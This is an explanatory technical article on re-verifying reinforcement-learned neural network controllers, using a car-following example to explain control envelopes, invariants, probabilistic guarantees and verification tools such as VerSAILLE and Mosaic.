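# Re-verifying a neural policy after reinforcement learning

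## A safety proof and the controller it is about

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures a system and sets what the system does next. Examples include thermostats, autopilots and the cruise control in a car. For some controllers, engineers can prove mathematically that a particular accident never happens. Reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and reward, can then produce a replacement that does the same job more smoothly or on less fuel. The old proof does not cover the replacement, because it is a different controller, so someone has to establish a guarantee for the network itself, which is called re-verification.

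### The policy and its environment

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, work through an example in which one car follows another along a single lane. Ten times a second, a computer in the rear car reads the gap to the car ahead and the speed at which the gap is shrinking, then picks an acceleration. The acceleration is the *action*. The two readings are the *state*, which is the information needed to work out what the system does next under a given action. The *policy* is the function that turns a state into an action, and in a trained system it is a neural network. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the *environment* as everything outside the decision-maker, so it includes the rear car's own engine, brakes and tyres as well as the road.

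A policy receives only sensor readings, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the common simplification of assuming that these observations reveal the full state. The car example makes the same assumption by treating the car's radar as perfect.

Each action changes the gap and the speed, which the policy receives a tenth of a second later, so the policy and environment form a *closed loop*. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy shapes the states it will meet, and that a policy that withstands small disturbances at every step can still fail in the long run as errors compound. A *safety property*, a precise statement of what must never happen, therefore usually concerns the loop. For the car, the property is that the gap never reaches zero.

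The network's behavior depends on its weights, which number about 13,000 in the larger of the networks that Teuber and colleagues trained for this task. During training, the network outputs a probability for each possible action. The training program picks an action at random according to these probabilities, runs the simulated car and records the reward that follows. It then adjusts the weights to make the action more probable in that state if the reward was higher than expected, or less probable if it was lower, and drives again with the changed network. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained car-following controllers this way for 200,000 steps. They gave up to 10 points a step for gentle driving and deducted 2,000 for a collision and 800 for letting the gap grow beyond 200 m.

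In that scheme, the penalty for a collision equals the reward for 200 perfectly gentle steps, or 20 seconds of driving. Training discourages collisions but does not rule them out. When Kresse and colleagues ran 1,000 test drives with a network from Teuber and colleagues, 12.7% ended in a crash. Controllers that Kresse and colleagues had repaired did not crash in any of their test drives from starting positions drawn the same way, so the crashes cannot be explained by starting positions that made them unavoidable.

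### Room to stop

Let p be the gap in metres and v the closing speed in metres per second, positive while the gap shrinks. (Kresse and colleagues give closing speeds a minus sign, so their formulas look different.) The car ahead keeps a constant speed, so only the rear car's acceleration a can change v. The value of a lies between −B, full braking, and A, full acceleration. The computer picks a value, holds it for T seconds and picks again. "Stopping" here means bringing the closing speed to zero, though both cars may still be doing 100 km/h.

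Suppose the computer picks a. Over the next T seconds the gap shrinks by vT + aT²/2, and the closing speed becomes v + aT. If the car brakes as hard as it can from then on, it uses up another (v + aT)²/(2B) metres before the gap stops shrinking, since braking at B from any speed w takes w²/(2B) metres. The choice of a is therefore safe if

p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

Teuber and colleagues set both A and B to 100 m/s², about ten times gravity. Values closer to those of a road car are A = 2 m/s² and B = 5 m/s², with T = 0.1 s. With these values and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the condition works out as follows.

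| Action for the next 0.1 s | Gap used in that time | Closing speed afterwards | Braking distance from there | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking (a = −5) | 0.975 m | 9.5 m/s | 9.025 m | 10.0 m |
| Coasting (a = 0) | 1.000 m | 10.0 m/s | 10.000 m | 11.0 m |
| Full acceleration (a = 2) | 1.010 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.404 m | 11.41 m |

These small differences can cause a crash. At a gap of 11.2 m, the car is allowed to coast. If it instead accelerates for a tenth of a second and then brakes with full force, it still hits the car ahead about 1.8 seconds later, at roughly 1.5 m/s. The controller makes eighteen decisions between the mistake and the crash, and each is the best available.

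Substituting a = −B into the condition cancels most of its terms and leaves p > v²/(2B). A car that satisfies this inequality can keep satisfying it by braking, but no controller can prevent a collision if the car is closing and violates it. The inequality must be strict because at equality the bumpers touch just as the closing speed reaches zero.

If the closing speed drops to zero partway through the T seconds, the gap is smallest at that moment rather than at the end, and the formula can give too small a required gap. At v = 0.2 m/s and a = −4 m/s², it gives 4 mm, but the car needs 5 mm. Teuber and colleagues add a clause for such cases. A millimetre matters little on the road, but without the clause the statement being proved would be false.

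### The baseline controller

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes a car-following model in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. In the model, the rear car may choose any acceleration from −B to A if it is a safe distance behind. A rule like this, which gives the permitted actions in each state, is called a control envelope, and many different controllers can satisfy the same verified envelope.

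A *baseline controller*, the one that engineers verified before any training, can be much simpler than that. This one coasts as long as the gap is more than twice what coasting requires. If the gap is smaller than that and shrinking, the controller brakes at full force until the gap stops shrinking. If the gap is not shrinking, it coasts. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it starts to brake when the gap is about 22 m, closes 10 m while braking, and settles 11 or 12 m behind the car ahead. Braking early and always at full force makes the ride uncomfortable, which is a fair reason to train a policy that also weighs comfort.

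The proof starts by assuming that p > v²/(2B) when the controller makes a decision. If the controller coasts, the gap is at least double what this condition requires. If it brakes, the condition for braking is the assumption itself. In both cases the car still has room to stop T seconds later, so the same argument applies to every later decision. The states with room to stop therefore form an *invariant*, a set that the system never leaves as long as the controller follows its rule. The gap is positive throughout this set, so the car never collides.

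### The five parts of a guarantee

A safety proof is about a controller, a model of the environment, a set of starting states, a horizon and a property. Omitting any of them makes the claim false or too vague to check.

The *controller* is the rule about doubled distances. The argument used that rule at each step, so it does not apply to a network that follows a different rule. The *model of the environment* consists of a car ahead that never changes speed, brakes that deliver B instantly, exact radar, and a decision every 0.1 s without fail. If the car ahead brakes, the closing speed rises even if the rear car does nothing, and 10 m is no longer enough. The *starting states* are those with room to stop. A car that starts 9 m behind and closing at 10 m/s will crash under any controller.

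The *horizon* is the number of steps or the length of time for which the guarantee holds, and for the baseline it is unlimited. The car that accelerated wrongly at 11.2 m is still three metres clear after one second, so it would count as safe under a one-second horizon. Teuber and colleagues argue that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. The *property* is that the gap stays above zero at all times, including between decisions. It does not cover comfort or the risk that someone runs into the rear car from behind.

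Teuber and colleagues put all five parts into one logical formula: if the initial conditions hold, the gap is above zero after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the environment responds. Other authors use different notation for the same parts. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) deals with an environment whose laws nobody has written down, but its guarantee has the same five parts.

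| Part | Teuber and colleagues | Kresse and colleagues | Cloete and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | a control envelope, then a network in its place | a function from states to actions, evaluated at fixed intervals | a policy that draws its actions at random |
| Environment | differential equations for gap and speed | a differential equation, with outer limits on what it can do in one interval | unknown transition probabilities, accessible only through test runs |
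| Starting states | all states with room to stop | a set made up of boxes | a probability distribution |
| Horizon | any number of rounds | a fixed number of steps, or unlimited if the reachable states stop spreading | a fixed number of steps |
| Property | gap above zero | no contact with a set of unsafe states | any statement about a run in a formal language of time |

### Certainty and probability

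The last column differs in kind from the others. A *deterministic guarantee* is a proof that no violation can occur for any state or disturbance in a stated set, so a single violating run would refute it. The baseline has a deterministic guarantee. A *probabilistic guarantee* is an upper bound on the probability of a violation. It requires a distribution of starting states, not just a set, because the probability of a crash depends on how often the car is in each situation. The 12.7% crash rate applies to one way of drawing the starting states, and the same network could well crash more often if more of them were close to the braking boundary.

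Test runs without a failure do not give a deterministic guarantee. Kresse and colleagues ran a controller for a different simulated car 1,000 times without a violation, but their verifier found a possible violation after three steps and so could not certify the controller. They leave open whether the violation could really occur but was too rare to appear in the runs, or whether it came only from the verifier's rough bounds on the car's motion.

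Probabilistic guarantees usually come with two numbers, which people mix up. One describes chance in the world. Suppose the radar occasionally loses sight of the car ahead, causing a collision on one trip in 10,000. In the setting of Cloete and colleagues, such chance can come from the starting state, the environment's response and the policy's own random draws. However often anyone tests the car, the collision rate can change only if the car, the policy or the traffic changes.

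The testers don't know the true probability of a collision. They have a finite number of trips, and even if none ended in a collision, they may have been lucky. *Confidence* accounts for that luck. In a theorem that Cloete and colleagues use, if every sampled run satisfies the property, then with confidence 1 − β the probability of a violation is at most ε. Here β is the risk of drawing a sample that gives too low a bound, and for a fixed ε it falls as the number of runs grows. If a hundred teams each tested the same car on fresh trips and computed a bound by the same method at 99% confidence, on average no more than one would publish a bound below the true probability, and that team could not tell that its bound was too low.

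"99.9% safe" could mean a violation probability of at most 0.001, which is a claim about the car, or 99.9% confidence in some much weaker bound, which is mostly a claim about the amount of testing. A reader needs both the bound and the confidence level, unless the transition probabilities are known. In that case, one can calculate the probability of failure from the model without sampling, so no confidence level is needed, but the result depends on those probabilities being right.

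The length and number of trips also matter once a guarantee is probabilistic. The baseline's guarantee holds for trips of any length and for any number of them. A bound of one collision in 10,000 trips limits the risk of each trip. If the risk equals that bound and is independent between trips, a fleet that drives 10,000 trips has a 63% chance of at least one collision.

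## What reinforcement learning changes and why the proof no longer applies

Suppose the engineers train a network to follow the car ahead more closely than the baseline does, and install it in the same car. The brakes, the radar, the traffic and the requirement that the gap remain above zero all stay the same. The controller is the only one of the guarantee's five parts that changes, but the proof relied on the old controller at every step.

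### A premise about the old controller's actions

The baseline only coasts or brakes at full force, and its proof has one case for each. A network might accelerate gently at a gap of 14 m, which neither case covers. Teuber and colleagues replace the control envelope in their logical formula with the network and ask whether the car still never crashes. The rest of the formula is unchanged, but the result is a new claim and needs a new proof.

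The new claim can be false. A policy rewarded for short gaps might accelerate fully at a gap of 11.2 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the mistake described earlier. A tenth of a second later the gap is 10.19 m but stopping takes 10.40 m, so no controller can prevent the crash. An alarm that triggers only at a gap of zero would not have gone off yet, because the car ahead is still ten metres away.

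The network may still be safe even though the proof no longer applies. For example, a network that braked at full force in every state would never crash in this model, but the baseline's proof would not cover it either.

### States the old controller never visited

Once the baseline starts to brake, it keeps braking until the gap stops shrinking. A car that starts 50 m back and closes at 10 m/s therefore never comes nearer than 11 m, and it is still at least 13.5 m behind when its closing speed has fallen to 5 m/s. The trained policy might be 4 m behind at that closing speed. This is safe, since stopping takes 2.5 m, but the baseline never gets that close from the same start.

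The baseline's proof covers the 4 m state because it applies to any starting state with room to stop. Many other verification results cover fewer states. If the engineers had computed every state the baseline can reach from 50 m and found no collision among them, their result would not cover a 4 m gap. Evidence for the environment model can be limited in the same way. If engineers compared the radar with a tape measure only at distances the baseline kept, they don't know how accurate it is at 4 m.

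*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes how an earlier verification result for a car's vision network can stop holding when someone fine-tunes the weights or when the network receives inputs outside the verified range. Reinforcement learning can cause both at once, since new weights change the policy's actions, which lead to new states.

The new states then become the training data, while states that the policy no longer visits drop out. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes how retraining on a different distribution of data can dramatically change a network's trained behavior, a risk known as catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same weights for every state, so an adjustment that improves driving at 30 m can alter the action at 11 m. Kresse and colleagues therefore caution against relying on retraining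 even as a repair, since it may introduce new failures elsewhere.

### Reward and the safety margin

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the baseline stops coasting at a gap of 22 m, although it could safely coast until 11 m. Its switching point could therefore be off by almost 11 m without causing a crash. A reward for shorter gaps encourages the policy to use up this margin. As the gap shrinks from 11.41 m to 10 m, the highest safe acceleration at that closing speed falls from 2 m/s² to −5 m/s². A network that stops accelerating 22 cm too late would still choose full acceleration at 11.2 m and crash. Test drives can easily miss this error because full acceleration is unsafe while coasting is still safe in a zone only 41 cm deep, and a car closing at 10 m/s covers a metre between decisions. About three in five cars coasting through the zone would make no decision there.

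Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this tendency. They consider training that maximises expected reward while keeping an expected cost, such as the number of collisions, at or below a limit. If every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, then every policy that earns the most reward possible within the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit.

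The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0.05, a cautious policy averages 0.02, and the highest-reward policy averages 0.50. Using the highest-reward policy on 6.25% of trips and the cautious one on the rest brings the average cost to exactly 0.05 and raises the average reward. The cautious policy was therefore not the best one allowed, and the same argument works for any policy whose average cost is below the limit.

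The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions, and to the best policy that exists, which training may not find. Fan and colleagues say that standard methods often stop short of the limit, and they designed their own method to raise the cost of a policy that is too cautious. The theorem is also trivial if the limit is zero, since every permitted policy then has a cost of zero. Given the theorem, people who set a tolerance should expect successful training to use all of it.

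Cloete and colleagues saw the same tendency in a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. They started with a policy trained to do this reliably, then trained it further with a reward for speed. As they allowed larger departures from the original policy, the robot's paths bent more tightly around the hazard. A separate policy, trained for speed without regard to the hazard, drove straight at the goal. But when they limited the departure during training, the robot became faster without a clear rise in violations, so a performance gain does not have to reduce safety.

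The reward score does not show which of these has happened. *VESPA* (2026), a study of tree-shaped policies on two classic control problems, found that a policy's average reward was decoupled from the number of steps for which a verifier could prove it safe.

### Test results that belong to the old policy

A guarantee from test runs fails to transfer because changing the controller changes the distribution of trips. Suppose the engineers had recorded 10,000 trips with the baseline and derived a bound on its collision probability. The calculation treats those trips as independent draws from one distribution, which depends on the starting states, the traffic and the controller. If all the recorded trips began 50 m back at a closing speed of 10 m/s, none of them contains a decision at 11.2 m at that speed, and a million more trips with the baseline would not include one either.

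Cloete and colleagues identify the change in distribution with every update as the obstacle to using sampled guarantees in reinforcement learning. They address it by capping how much more probable the new policy can make any action than the old policy did. Without such a cap, the old bound does not limit the new policy's collision probability.

### How much safety further training can erase

In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured the loss directly by training networks to be safe on one task, training them further on a second task and then returning them to the first.

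The experiments used two small grid worlds in which the player can move up, down, left or right. In Frozen Lake, reaching a goal earns 1 point and falling into a hole ends the episode. Its two tasks have holes in different places, and the network's input includes a label for the current task. In Poisoned Apple, a safe apple earns 1 point, and a poisoned one subtracts 1 point but doesn't end the episode. The tasks differ in where the apples are, and the input has no task label.

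The researchers call a state *safety-critical* if at least one move there could lead straight to a hole or a poisoned apple. They count the network as safe in that state if its greedy action, the one with the highest probability, is safe. After ordinary training on the first task, they tuned each network further until it was safe in every critical state. They then compared four arms:

- no further training;
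- unconstrained fine-tuning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm;
- PPO with elastic weight consolidation, a soft penalty on changing weights that mattered for the first task;
- SafeAdapt, their own method, which returns the weights after each update to a region proved safe for the first task.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs with different random seeds. Both safety columns refer to the first task.

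| World and further training | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe episodes | Reward, first task | Reward, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, none | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained PPO | 0.88 ± 0.00 | 0.10 ± 0.30 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, soft penalty | 0.94 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.49 | 0.30 ± 0.46 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
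| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.90 ± 0.30 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, none | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.96 ± 0.00 | −0.04 ± 0.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained PPO | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.91 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, soft penalty | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.02 ± 0.32 | 0.86 ± 0.30 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.91 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.00 |

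On Frozen Lake, unconstrained training left the network safe in 88% of critical states, but only 10% of episodes were safe. A single bad choice makes an episode unsafe if it lies on the network's route. The safe-episode rate had a mean of 0.10 and a spread of 0.30, which is what one wholly safe run and nine wholly unsafe ones would give. The soft penalty's 0.60 ± 0.49 fits six wholly safe runs and four wholly unsafe ones, so the penalty seems to have worked completely or not at all, depending on the random seed.

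Poisoned Apple is the more worrying case for a tester because every test episode was safe after every kind of training, even though unconstrained PPO and the soft penalty each left the network choosing an unsafe action in an average of 7% of critical states. The network never reached those states in the tests, but it might have reached one from a different starting square.

The damage was worse on three other Frozen Lake layouts, of 4×4, 6×6 and 8×8 squares. After unconstrained training, the network was safe in 53%, 52% and 49% of critical states, and no episode was safe on any layout. With the soft penalty, the share of critical states with a safe choice rose with lake size, from 67% to 74% to 79%, but the share of safe episodes fell from 30% on the smallest lake to 10% and 12% on the larger two. SafeAdapt kept both shares at 100%, though its average reward on the second task was 0.88 on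 the largest lake, against 1.00 for the other two methods.

These experiments measured safety on the first task after training on a second, whereas the engineers with the car have only one task. On the second lake, nothing rewarded the network for avoiding the first lake's holes. A car policy that trains for shorter gaps still encounters the same hazard and is still penalized for collisions. The results therefore show that further training can destroy safe behavior that it no longer exercises, even when the network can tell the tasks apart, as in Frozen Lake. They do not show whether, or how often, training for performance on a single task does the same. It might do so in states that the improving policy has stopped visiting, but that is an inference.

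The safety label in these grids is also based only on the result of the next move. That is enough where the player can turn at any square, but the car's acceleration at 11.2 m would count as safe, because the next state is not yet a collision. A label for the car would have to mark every action that leaves too little room to stop as unsafe.

### What survives training

The environment model still applies because training the network does not change the brakes, but someone has to check the model's accuracy in the states that the new policy visits. The property also stays the same. The invariant p > v²/(2B) can be reused because it describes what the brakes can do from a given state, which does not depend on the controller. An invariant based on the baseline policy's behavior, such as "the gap never falls below 11 m", could not be reused. The theorem prover and the simulator can be reused,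 as can the formula that Teuber and colleagues derive from the control envelope to test whether an acceleration is permitted in a given state.

The proof step that relied on the baseline's actions no longer holds after reinforcement learning. The set of states the baseline could reach, its measured collision rate and any bound the engineers derived from its test runs also do not apply to the new policy.

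A baseline controller's guarantee does not carry over to a network trained alongside it. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a network learns to adjust a conventional controller's commands while the controller is gradually phased out during training. The network then drives alone, and the paper acknowledges that the method gives up the explicit, verifiable constraints of classical control.

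More of the earlier analysis can be reused if the old controller was itself a verified network. Cheng and Yan proposed reusing parts of it, including bounds on how fast the network's output can change with its input, so that only a small part of the new network needs formal analysis. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) introduced a verifier for updated networks, because fully verifying each one again takes a lot of computation and developers were still judging networks mainly by test accuracy. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* attaches a certificate to the network for each verified property. SafeAdapt determines the safe region of weights before the new training begins. All of these methods start from a verified network, so they cannot help when a network first replaces a hand-written rule.

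### An inventory of changes

The policy to check is everything between the sensors and the actuators, including the code around the network. Before any check, the engineers should fill in each line below twice, once for the system they will verify and once for the system they will install. If any line differs, the check covers a different controller from the one in the car. The examples assume a closing speed of 10 m/s.

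| Item | What to record | A difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file, with a checksum | Someone trains the network for another thousand steps after the check |
| Input normalisation | The constants that rescale each reading | Subtracting an average gap of 29 m instead of 30 m has the same effect as making every gap a metre longer |
| Action clipping | The limits on the network's output | Raising the limit from 2 to 3 m/s² raises the gap needed for full acceleration from 11.41 m to 11.62 m |
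| Greedy or sampled actions | How the program picks an action from the probabilities | A rare unsafe action never occurs in greedy tests but does occur on the road |
| Number format | Precision, hardware and order of operations | Rounding tips a close choice from coasting to accelerating |
| Observation set | Every reading, with its unit, range and delay | A radar reading that arrives one step late overstates the gap by a metre |
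| Control rate | The time between decisions | At 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, coasting needs 12 m instead of 11 m |

The same policy can be safe when it acts greedily, always taking its most probable action, and unsafe when it samples its actions. Anisimov and colleagues give an example with five actions, in which the safe one has a probability of 25% and each of the four unsafe ones has 18.75%. The greedy action is safe, but a program that samples from these probabilities picks an unsafe action three times out of four.

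Computers round, so a sum can depend on the number format and the order of operations. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done before adding the 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this example to argue that verifiers bound the wrong model of a network, the full-precision one, while the deployed network may add the same numbers in another order or at lower precision.

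The control rate can change for reasons unrelated to the car. Cloete and colleagues made their simulated robot decide a tenth as often as the default because their bound weakens with every decision in a run. In the car, the same change would mean one decision a second, and coasting at a closing speed of 10 m/s would need 20 m.

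## Proving that the new policy stays within limits already verified

A proof about a control envelope covers every controller that takes only permitted actions, not just the one rule that the baseline's proof covered. If the trained network takes only permitted actions in every state of the invariant, the existing envelope proof covers it too. The engineers therefore have to check that the network's choices in those states are permitted, but they don't need a new argument about brakes or distances.

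### An envelope for the car

The stopping condition already determines which accelerations are safe in each state, so it can serve as the car's envelope. Let s = p − v²/(2B) be the *spare distance*, the part of the gap that would be left over after braking at full force. Rearranging the stopping condition gives

s > (1 + a/B)(vT + aT²/2).

The second bracket is how much the gap shrinks before the next decision. With A = 2 and B = 5, the first bracket is 0 for full braking, 1 for coasting and 1.4 for full acceleration.

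The envelope permits full braking. It also permits any acceleration between −B and A that meets both this condition and the earlier clause about the closing speed reaching zero partway through the interval. If s is positive and the controller takes a permitted action, then regardless of how it chose that action, s is positive again at the next decision and the gap stays above zero in between.

A controller *refines* an envelope if the envelope permits every action the controller can take. Both the baseline and a controller that always brakes refine this envelope. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) recommends making envelopes as general as possible, because one proof then covers more controllers.

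### From a proof to a query

VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues introduced, turns a proved envelope into a question about a network. It starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. For the car, the proved statement is

s > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)\*] p > 0.

Here *ctrl* is the envelope and *plant* is the motion of the cars for up to T seconds. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that p > 0 holds after every possible run of the program inside them.

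Next, a technique called ModelPlex derives a *monitor formula* from the envelope. This is plain arithmetic about a state and an action, with no programs or differential equations, and an action that satisfies it is one the envelope permits. Engineers can also evaluate the formula while a controller runs, but VerSAILLE uses it before the controller is installed. Leaving out the clause about stopping partway, the car's monitor formula is

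a = −B, or −B ≤ a ≤ A and s > (1 + a/B)(vT + aT²/2).

The query is then "invariant implies monitor formula", with the network's output in place of a. A network verifier searches for a counterexample, a state with s > 0 where the network's action violates the monitor formula. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds none, the original safety statement still holds when the network replaces *ctrl*. To make that substitution precise, they define a program in the logic that behaves exactly like the network.

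The invariant in the query excludes states without room to stop. The guarantee never covered them, so the network's actions there are irrelevant.

### The query for the car

With A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.1, the query covers every gap and closing speed with p > v²/10. In each such state, the network's acceleration must either be −5 or satisfy

p − v²/10 > (1 + a/5)(0.1v + 0.005a).

The table applies this to some choices that a network might make.

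| Gap | Closing speed | Network's action | Spare distance | Spare distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 10 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 4.0 m | 1.10 m | permitted |
| 11.2 m | 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.2 m | 1.41 m | counterexample |
| 10.3 m | 10 m/s | −4.5 m/s² | 0.3 m | 0.10 m | permitted |
| 10.3 m | 10 m/s | 0 | 0.3 m | 1.00 m | counterexample |
| 4 m | 5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m | 0.71 m | permitted |
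| 9 m | 10 m/s | any | −1.0 m | – | outside the invariant |

The second row is the mistake from the earlier example, and the query catches it at the moment of decision.

As the spare distance of a closing car approaches zero, the only permitted action is full braking, or −5, so a network that outputs −4.99 fails. Clipping helps because it turns a raw output of −6 into exactly −5, but the verifier must then analyze the clipped output. The network must also always choose its most likely action, because a policy that samples accelerations from a normal distribution occasionally accelerates even at the braking boundary, and training cannot reduce that probability to zero.

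### Why single decisions are enough

The query covers one decision at a time, but the guarantee has no time limit. The query establishes that, in any state with room to stop, the network outputs an action the envelope permits. The envelope's proof establishes that every permitted action keeps the gap positive and leaves room to stop at the next decision. The same reasoning then applies to that decision and each one after it, as it did for the baseline.

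This division of labour suits repeated training. Teuber and colleagues analyze the physics once and reuse the resulting formulas for every later network. If the engineers train the car's policy for another thousand steps, they must rerun the network check, but the proof about braking remains valid.

Networks learn from a bounded range of inputs, and Teuber and colleagues checked theirs only for gaps up to 100 m and relative speeds up to 200 m/s in either direction. Their theorem therefore covers only runs that stay within this range. If the network lets the gap grow to 101 m, the theorem no longer covers the run, even if the gap later shrinks again. A deployed car would need a verified rule for gaps beyond 100 m that returns it to the range with room to stop.

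### Curved conditions and linear verifiers

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, in which variables are multiplied by constants and added. The car's query contains v² and the product of a and v. It also combines conditions with "and" and "or" in ways that standard verifiers don't accept. Mosaic, the second method from Teuber and colleagues, splits such a query into pieces that standard verifiers can handle.

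Mosaic first adds straight-line approximations of each curved condition. For closing speeds v from 0 to 20 m/s, any car with a gap p above 40 m has room to stop, and so does any car closing at 10 m/s or less with a gap above 10 m. Conversely, every car with room to stop satisfies p > 2v − 10, a line that touches the braking curve at 10 m/s. A car 8 m behind and closing at 5 m/s falls between these approximations, so they cannot show whether it has room to stop. Mosaic keeps the original curved conditions for such cases.

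Mosaic then divides the possible inputs into tiles that do not overlap and lists the unsafe outputs for each one. Without the tiles, a verifier would analyze the same inputs again for every combination of unsafe conditions. For the largest aircraft query from Teuber and colleagues, discussed below, simply expanding the formula could produce 39 trillion combinations, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

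A standard verifier checks each tile. The networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the inputs divide into regions on which the whole network is a single linear formula. Any region with a possible violation goes to an exact arithmetic solver along with its formula. Suppose the formula in one region is a = 2(p − v) − 1. At a gap p of 11.2 m and a closing speed v of 10 m/s, the network outputs 1.4 m/s². That requires a gap of 11.29 m, so the violation is real. Substituting the formula for a leaves only p and v, so the solver's problem has two variables regardless of the network's size.

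The exact step discards violations that came only from the straight-line approximations. Teuber and colleagues prove that, within the checked range, Mosaic reports a network as unsafe exactly when some input breaks the original condition. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units, and the largest networks they verified had 270.

### Cars, aircraft and an airship

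Teuber and colleagues trained two networks for cruise control, one with two layers of 64 units and one with four. Each analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs. A bad decision at a gap of about 5 m and a closing speed of about 25 m/s caused one simulated crash. Even with the model's very strong brakes, the car needs 3.1 m to stop from that speed. It covers 2.5 m between decisions, so coasting for one more step would make a crash unavoidable.

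The researchers trained the network for two more rounds, starting about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions. The verifier then proved the network safe except in a small area with gaps of at most 8 cm and closing speeds of at most 2 m/s, where they suggest using a backup controller that brakes. The proof took 124 seconds with the coarsest approximation and 70 seconds with a finer one. On the same query, general-purpose arithmetic solvers ended without an answer, ran out of memory, or reached the 12-hour limit.

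The aircraft networks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another plane approaches. They are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions with as few alerts as possible, and each has six layers of 45 units. An earlier project had already proved an envelope in the same logic, so the researchers did not have to write one. They checked eight situations, each defined by the previous advice to the pilot, with the other plane in level flight. They left out the advice that there is no conflict.

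The networks were safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. The "do not climb" case needed the exact solver because the approximations alone gave false alarms. The other six situations were unsafe. The verifier took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours for each and listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions with counterexamples. In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network switches the instruction to a descent at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. A partial search with the other plane climbing or descending found counterexamples even in the two situations that were safe for level flight.

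In the third case, steering under uncertainty, a network steers an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 test steps without a crash. But in 4.1 hours, the verifier found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and confirmed real counterexamples in 72 regions. Training and testing had both used uniformly random gusts, which almost never produce the sequences that cause a crash. There may be more than 72 such regions, because the exact solver had only four seconds for each region and left some undecided.

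Only the retrained car network and two of the eight aircraft situations came close to full proofs. Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are safe over unlimited time. An engineer running such a check for the first time should therefore expect a list of counterexamples.

### A car ahead that may brake

In the running example, the car ahead never changes speed. Prebet and colleagues dropped that assumption for a highway-driving network trained by reinforcement learning. Their envelope allows the car ahead to brake as hard as it can at any moment, while the rear car's brakes may be weaker and its reaction time may vary. The network scores three actions (brake, idle and accelerate) instead of outputting an acceleration, and the car takes the highest-scoring one. The researchers therefore first proved that a controller with three scores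 and the right checks refines the envelope, then derived the network's query from that controller.

The first network was unsafe. In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions where the network broke the monitor formula. Simulations started from sample points in those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. In a separate test where the car ahead also made an emergency stop, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all from states with room to stop. The researchers attribute much of this to the training simulator, in which cars ahead rarely brake hard.

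A second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, was trained in traffic where other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step. It did not crash in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions in 1.9 hours, and simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. The test runs had no crashes because they rarely started in the unsafe regions.

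The simulator's coarse time step caused some crashes that seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with emergency stops, the rear car crashed even when it braked at full force from a state with room to stop. These crashes disappeared with finer time steps, but almost all of the network's own crashes from the same states remained.

A more basic mismatch was that the "brake" action in the networks that came with the case study did not always slow the car. It lowered the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would "brake" to a target of 15 m/s and still accelerate. The monitor formula assumes that braking slows the car, so a proof based on it would not have applied to these networks. The researchers had to train new networks whose actions set the acceleration directly.

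### When the old proof covers only one control law

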